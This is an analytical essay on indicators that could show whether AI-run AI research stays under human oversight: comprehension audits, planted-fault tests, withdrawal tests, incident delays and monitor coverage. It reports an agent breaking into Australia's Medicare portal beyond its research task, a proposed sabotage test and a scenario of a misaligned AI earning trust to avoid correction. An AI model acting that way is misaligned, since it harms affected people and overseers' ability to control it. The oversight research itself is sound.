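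Heidari and Mohseni suggest using the gap between verified and understood results to indicate how much a field depends on AI, and letting each field decide how large a gap to accept. In a renaissance, people could explain most of the results that matter for safety, even if they ignored thousands of others. In a hidden loss, that share would fall and nobody would know by how much. Nobody has measured what share of these results people can explain in any field.

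Bodkin and colleagues propose a "comprehension audit" to test whether people inside AI companies understand their own work. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as a change to the way the company trains its models, and calls in the people responsible at short notice. They have up to about ninety minutes to explain, without using AI, what they built, why they built it that way and how it can fail. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can. If they fail, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until someone understands it.

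Auditors can find a widespread problem by checking only a few projects. If staff don't understand a quarter of their projects, the chance that *n* random audits all miss the problem is 0.75^*n*, or about 7.5% for nine audits.

| Share of projects that staff would fail to explain | Audits for a 90% chance of finding at least one | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
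| 25% | 9 | 17 |

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial with 22 audits would take auditors about 1,000 hours and staff about 150, plus time to train the auditors. That is a small expense for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Staff could still cram for an audit, and auditors who depend on the company for income or access might be lenient.

No AI company has tried such audits, and no leading one publishes a measure of how well its staff understand AI-written work. We have only hints, such as OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam's remark, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, that he barely looks at raw code anymore.

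### Planting faults

In a *seeded-fault test*, someone plants known errors or threats to see how many the reviewers catch. In 2015, undercover investigators from the Department of Homeland Security tried to carry mock weapons and explosives past American airport screeners, and succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. The airports had gone more than 13 years without another attack like those of September 2001, but that record was almost no evidence of how well the screeners caught threats.

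An inspector can also use such a test to estimate how many real faults remain. Suppose the inspector plants 20 faults in an AI-written program, and the reviewers find 12 of them along with 30 real ones. They have caught 60% of the planted faults. If the real faults are equally hard to find, the program had about 50 of them, and about 20 remain. If the planted faults were easier to find, more than 20 remain.

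Planting faults in work and counting how many reviewers catch could help tell the two futures apart. In a renaissance, reviewers would keep catching most serious faults, or people would notice that they weren't and act. In a hidden loss of control, reviewers would catch few of the faults, but their reviews would still look thorough. Companies could game the test by planting obvious faults or warning the reviewers, and even an honest inspector can plant only faults they have thought of. A manager facing a deadline may also ignore a fault that a reviewer has caught, so the test should follow each fault until someone fixes it.

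*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for AI companies in which staff instruct an AI system to sabotage research and see whether the company's normal oversight catches it. It also suggests examining mistakes that got through, to learn who or what had reviewed them and how long they took to find.

No AI company has published the catch rate of its human reviewers. The Decoder reports that Anthropic found automatic review by Claude would have stopped roughly one in three of the bugs that had caused incidents on its chatbot site. That figure measures an AI reviewer, and the bugs had all passed earlier checks, so they were probably harder to find than most. The best evidence about people comes from medicine. In Dratsch's experiment, which was in effect a seeded-fault test, radiologists misread most of the mammograms on which the suggestion they were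 told came from an AI was wrong.

### When people overrule the AI

The number of times people overrule an AI system is hard to interpret because it falls both when the AI improves and when people stop paying attention. It becomes useful when someone also finds out whether the person or the AI was right. The table gives invented figures for a reviewer who checks 1,000 AI decisions.

| | AI errors | Times overruled | Rightly overruled | Share of errors caught |
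|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 50 | 60 | 40 | 80% |
| Later, with an attentive reviewer | 10 | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Later, with a reviewer who is mostly guessing | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10% |

In both later rows, the AI is much better than today and the reviewer overrules it ten times. A company that reported only the overruling rate would report 1% in either case. To learn who was right, the company would have to wait for the outcome or ask independent experts to judge a sample. Either way, it would need to include decisions that nobody questioned. Reviewers who knew about the count could improve their record by correcting trivial mistakes, so the experts should weight errors by the harm they would do.

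Nobody publishes this figure for AI research. The closest measurement is in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how the company's researchers use AI agents. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This suggests that agents still needed people for longer tasks. But OpenAI did not establish whether each intervention was right, and a person who doesn't understand the code can still send work back because the output looks wrong.

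### Working without AI

In a *withdrawal test*, an organisation can measure how much output falls without AI, how many more mistakes people make, and how long they take to recover. The two futures differ in whether people can actually switch the system off, keep everything safe while it is off, and replace it with a different one if they want to. The fall in output doesn't distinguish them, because both involve deep dependence.

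Taking AI away for a day mostly measures the inconvenience of losing a tool, and no company will give it up for a year to learn more. A more realistic test might take AI away from a randomly chosen tenth of teams for a month and compare them with the rest. Managers could make the results look better by choosing a quiet month or letting staff prepare. A company's refusal to run the test would be only partly informative, since the company might worry more about falling behind its rivals than about what the test would show.

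The Polish colonoscopy study came close to such a test without anyone planning it. No AI company has published a planned one.

OpenAI came closest by accident when it restricted its model Astra to more secure computers on 7 August 2026, because early evidence suggested the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for one type of training on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decrease, so total use fell by about 2%.

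This is good evidence that OpenAI could restrict its newest model quickly, but very weak evidence about dependence, because researchers moved the computing power to other models and still used AI agents every day. They also had less human help to fall back on. OpenAI reports that fewer researchers were coming to sessions where colleagues helped them with failed experiments, and that one team had stopped holding them. That probably saved everyone time, but after a few years nobody may be left who knows how to run the sessions. Moon and Boudreaux want organisations to check for such losses, alongside their counts of who can settle a decision.

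### How long incidents stay unknown

The time between an incident and its discovery shows how quickly people could correct a system that had gone wrong. This delay would shrink in a renaissance as monitoring improved, but it would grow in a hidden loss of control, and outsiders would often find the damage before the developer did.

Australia has an unusually detailed record of one such delay. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and the agent lacked the safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get private data from another Australian agency, it found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent read patients' records. The dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's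 Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff notice the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
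| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness | 88 |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 92 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and about 29 more to tell anyone in Australia. It reported the breach to an address meant for tips from the public. The Australian government was slow too, taking nine days to pass a warning from the agency to its own AI safety experts. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reports that the agent might also have compromised three other government systems.

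The delay could easily have been longer. Nobody in Australia had noticed the breach, and OpenAI found it only by looking back over billions of agent runs. Such reviews are good, but they raise the average delay because they uncover old incidents that would otherwise have stayed unknown. A fairer measure would be the share of incidents from each month that were discovered within 30 days of happening. Even that leaves out incidents that nobody ever finds, and a company could improve its figure by not searching its old records.

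The developer usually knows when an incident happened, and the victim knows when the warning arrived, so outsiders need both records to measure the delay. The Australian records became public because Senator Fatima Payman asked for them. OpenAI flagged another agent within 15 minutes, so a fast response is possible, but this one case doesn't show how common it is.

### AI's share of AI research, and people's oversight of it

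In both futures, AI does more and more of the research on AI. The futures differ in the *oversight gap*, Chan and colleagues' term for the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. In a renaissance, the gap stays small because people build better tools for overseeing AI, or because AI makes fewer mistakes. In a hidden loss of control, AI work grows much faster than anyone's ability to oversee it.

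Until June 2026, AI agents at OpenAI's research organisation worked fewer total hours than people did. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every one that people worked. An hour of an agent's time isn't worth the same as an hour of a researcher's, so this doesn't mean AI did three-quarters of the work.

The best figures on oversight come from Anthropic. IT之家 reports that the company's agents made more than a billion decisions in August and that an automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in all. A separate monitor flags 0.1% to 0.2% of agent activity for closer review. If the roughly 100,000 transcripts flagged each week are that 0.1% to 0.2%, agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People review about 50 of them, or roughly one in every 1 to 2 million.

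Nobody outside the company knows whether the monitors pick the right 50 transcripts. Planting a few dangerous ones and checking whether the monitors pick them would be a good way to find out. Nobody has a figure for how much oversight the research needs either, so there is no published measurement of the gap between the oversight it needs and the oversight it gets.

Companies can also choose flattering ways to measure automation. In May, METR criticised Anthropic for counting a missing answer as a "no" when it summarised a small staff survey, and recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options. METR also noted that respondents to such surveys find it hard to judge how much AI helps them.

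Nearly all of these data belong to the companies. Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and have them monitor such measures. If it does, outsiders will no longer have to rely on the company's summaries. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, and governments could publish industry totals. IFP, an American think tank, wants Congress to require more transparency about automated AI research, including incident reports.

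### Results outside the computer

Outcomes that independent people can measure, such as death rates and energy prices, are another way to tell real progress from apparent progress. If AI cures diseases, fewer people will die of them, and if it designs better power plants, electricity should get cheaper. In Catalini and colleagues' Hollow Economy, reported output would rise sharply while death rates and energy prices hardly changed.

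Measuring these outcomes wouldn't reveal every hidden loss of control. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, a misaligned AI cures most diseases to earn trust. Falling death rates would therefore be strong evidence that AI was producing something valuable, but not that people could still correct it.

They also change slowly and for many reasons. American life expectancy reached a record of about 79 years in 2024, partly because of a fall in drug overdose deaths that had little to do with AI. American households paid more for electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and the data centres that run AI may have contributed. To separate AI's effect from other causes, researchers would have to compare places or diseases where AI arrived at different times.

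National statistics offices and hospitals hold most of these data, so an AI company would find them harder to manipulate than its own figures. That protection would weaken if AI systems also collected and summarised the statistics, so people should keep checking a sample by hand. Nobody has yet traced a change in national death rates or energy prices to AI-driven research.

### What one good test is worth

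These tests don't have to be perfect to be useful. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI company has a serious hidden problem with its oversight. Suppose also that an outside test catches 60% of such problems and raises a false alarm at 5% of sound companies.

| Out of 1,000 companies | Test comes back clean | Test raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with a hidden problem | 40 | 60 |
| 900 without one | 855 | 45 |
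| Chance of a hidden problem | 40 of 895, or about 4.5% | 60 of 105, or about 57% |

A clean result more than halves the estimate, whereas years of good results in the earlier example lowered it only from 10% to 9.6%. An alarm is a very good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that something is wrong, since 45 of the 105 companies that set it off are sound.

A second clean test of the same quality would lower the estimate to about 1.9% if the reasons it missed problems were unrelated to the first test's, but it would add nothing if it missed exactly the same problems. Combining different kinds of test, such as planted faults and comprehension audits, is therefore better than repeating one.

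Gaming the test could destroy most of this value. If companies learned to prepare for the test so well that it caught only 10% of hidden problems, a clean result would lower the estimate only from 10% to 9.5%. The companies would look better than before, because the test would flag fewer of them. Inspectors therefore have to keep measuring the catch rate and keep some of their methods secret.

### What people already track

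The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators and news of gradual disempowerment in the economy, culture and society. AI's influence will grow in both futures, so these indicators can distinguish the two only if they also show whether people can still direct or reverse what AI does.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for disempowerment. Two of the four researchers, including Sharma, worked at Anthropic, and another had helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*. They looked for conversations that could lead people to believe false things, hand over their moral judgments or act against their own values. In one pattern, people asked Claude for word-for-word romantic messages across dozens of exchanges and appeared to send them unchanged. The researchers don't count every lost skill as disempowerment,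 because a sailor who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but has GPS can still go where they want.

Anthropic reports severe potential for disempowerment in about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject. The most common severe form, a distorted view of reality, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000. Anthropic points out that even a low rate affects many people when so many use AI. Moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but this trend comes from conversations on which users chose to give feedback, so it could reflect a change in who gave feedback.

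In a renaissance, the rate should stay low or fall as developers correct the problem. It should rise if people are gradually losing the ability to judge for themselves, particularly in work that affects others. But the study measured the potential for harm more than harm itself, because a transcript seldom shows what someone did afterwards. It also examined conversations one at a time, so it couldn't detect a loss of influence over companies or governments.

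Users rated these conversations higher than average, which is perhaps the most useful finding for choosing indicators. Customer satisfaction could therefore rise as people gave up more of their judgment, and an AI company that relied on it might mistake a growing problem for success.

### Readings for late 2026

| Indicator | In a renaissance | In a hidden loss of control | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
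| AI work that gets an independent check | Stays high where mistakes are costly | Falls there too as output grows | Formal proofs for 42–45% of OpenAI's October mathematics papers; human review of under 30% of bulk changes in open-source AI projects |
| Verified results that people can explain | High for results that affect safety | Falls without anyone knowing | **Not measured** |
| Planted faults that reviewers catch | Most of the serious ones | Few | **Not measured** for people who review AI research; radiologists were right on 20–45% of cases when the AI suggestion was wrong |
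| AI errors that people rightly overrule | Stays high as errors become rarer | Falls towards zero | **Not measured**; people intervened in over half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks |
| Work during a planned withdrawal of AI | Slower but safe | Unsafe, or nobody can switch the AI off | **Not measured** |
| Delay before people learn of an incident | Shrinks | Grows, and outsiders find the damage first | From 15 minutes for OpenAI to flag one agent to 83 days for it to notify Australia of the Medicare breach |
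| AI's share of AI research against human oversight | Oversight keeps up with what the work needs | AI work grows much faster | 3.1 agent workdays per human workday at OpenAI; about 50 transcripts a week reach human reviewers at Anthropic; **gap not measured** |
| Death rates and energy prices | Fall | Hardly move, or fall because a misaligned AI wants trust | **AI's effect not measured** |
| Conversations with severe potential for disempowerment | Stay rare | Become common | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 for the most common form; moderate or severe cases rose during 2025 |
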